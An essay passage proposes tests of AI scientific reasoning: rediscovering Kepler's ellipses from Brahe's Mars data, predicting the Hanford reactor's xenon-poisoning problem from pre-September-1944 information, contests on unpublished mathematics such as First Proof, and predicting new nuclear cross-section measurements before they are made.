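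Historical problems in which the data were clearly sufficient would make better tests of reasoning. Pavel Panchekha suggests Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. Kepler worked from positions of Mars that Tycho Brahe had already recorded, and he had to separate the motion of Mars from that of the Earth, whose orbit he didn't know either. Since those records were enough for Kepler, missing data would not explain an AI's failure to make the same discovery from them.

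Physicists could build a similar test from the nuclear cases. Xenon poisoning would be a good choice because it concerns reactors, so nobody would have to train a model on weapons documents. The model would receive the information the Hanford physicists had before 27 September 1944 and list what could stop the reactor, with a probability and a size for each problem. The examiners would not mention xenon, and they would count false alarms as well as successes. They could then add later documents one at a time. If the model's answer suddenly improved after one measurement was added, that measurement probably supplied what was missing.

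Testing an AI on unpublished results avoids the problem of leaked answers. In February 2026 mathematicians ran a contest called First Proof, with ten research problems whose solutions they had kept unpublished. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six within the week allowed. Laboratories could run similar tests by asking an AI to predict experimental results, with error bars, shortly before measuring them. Nuclear physicists measure new cross sections every year, many of them for fusion power or medicine. A few hundred such predictions would give an actual error rate, and researchers could see whether it falls as the models improve.
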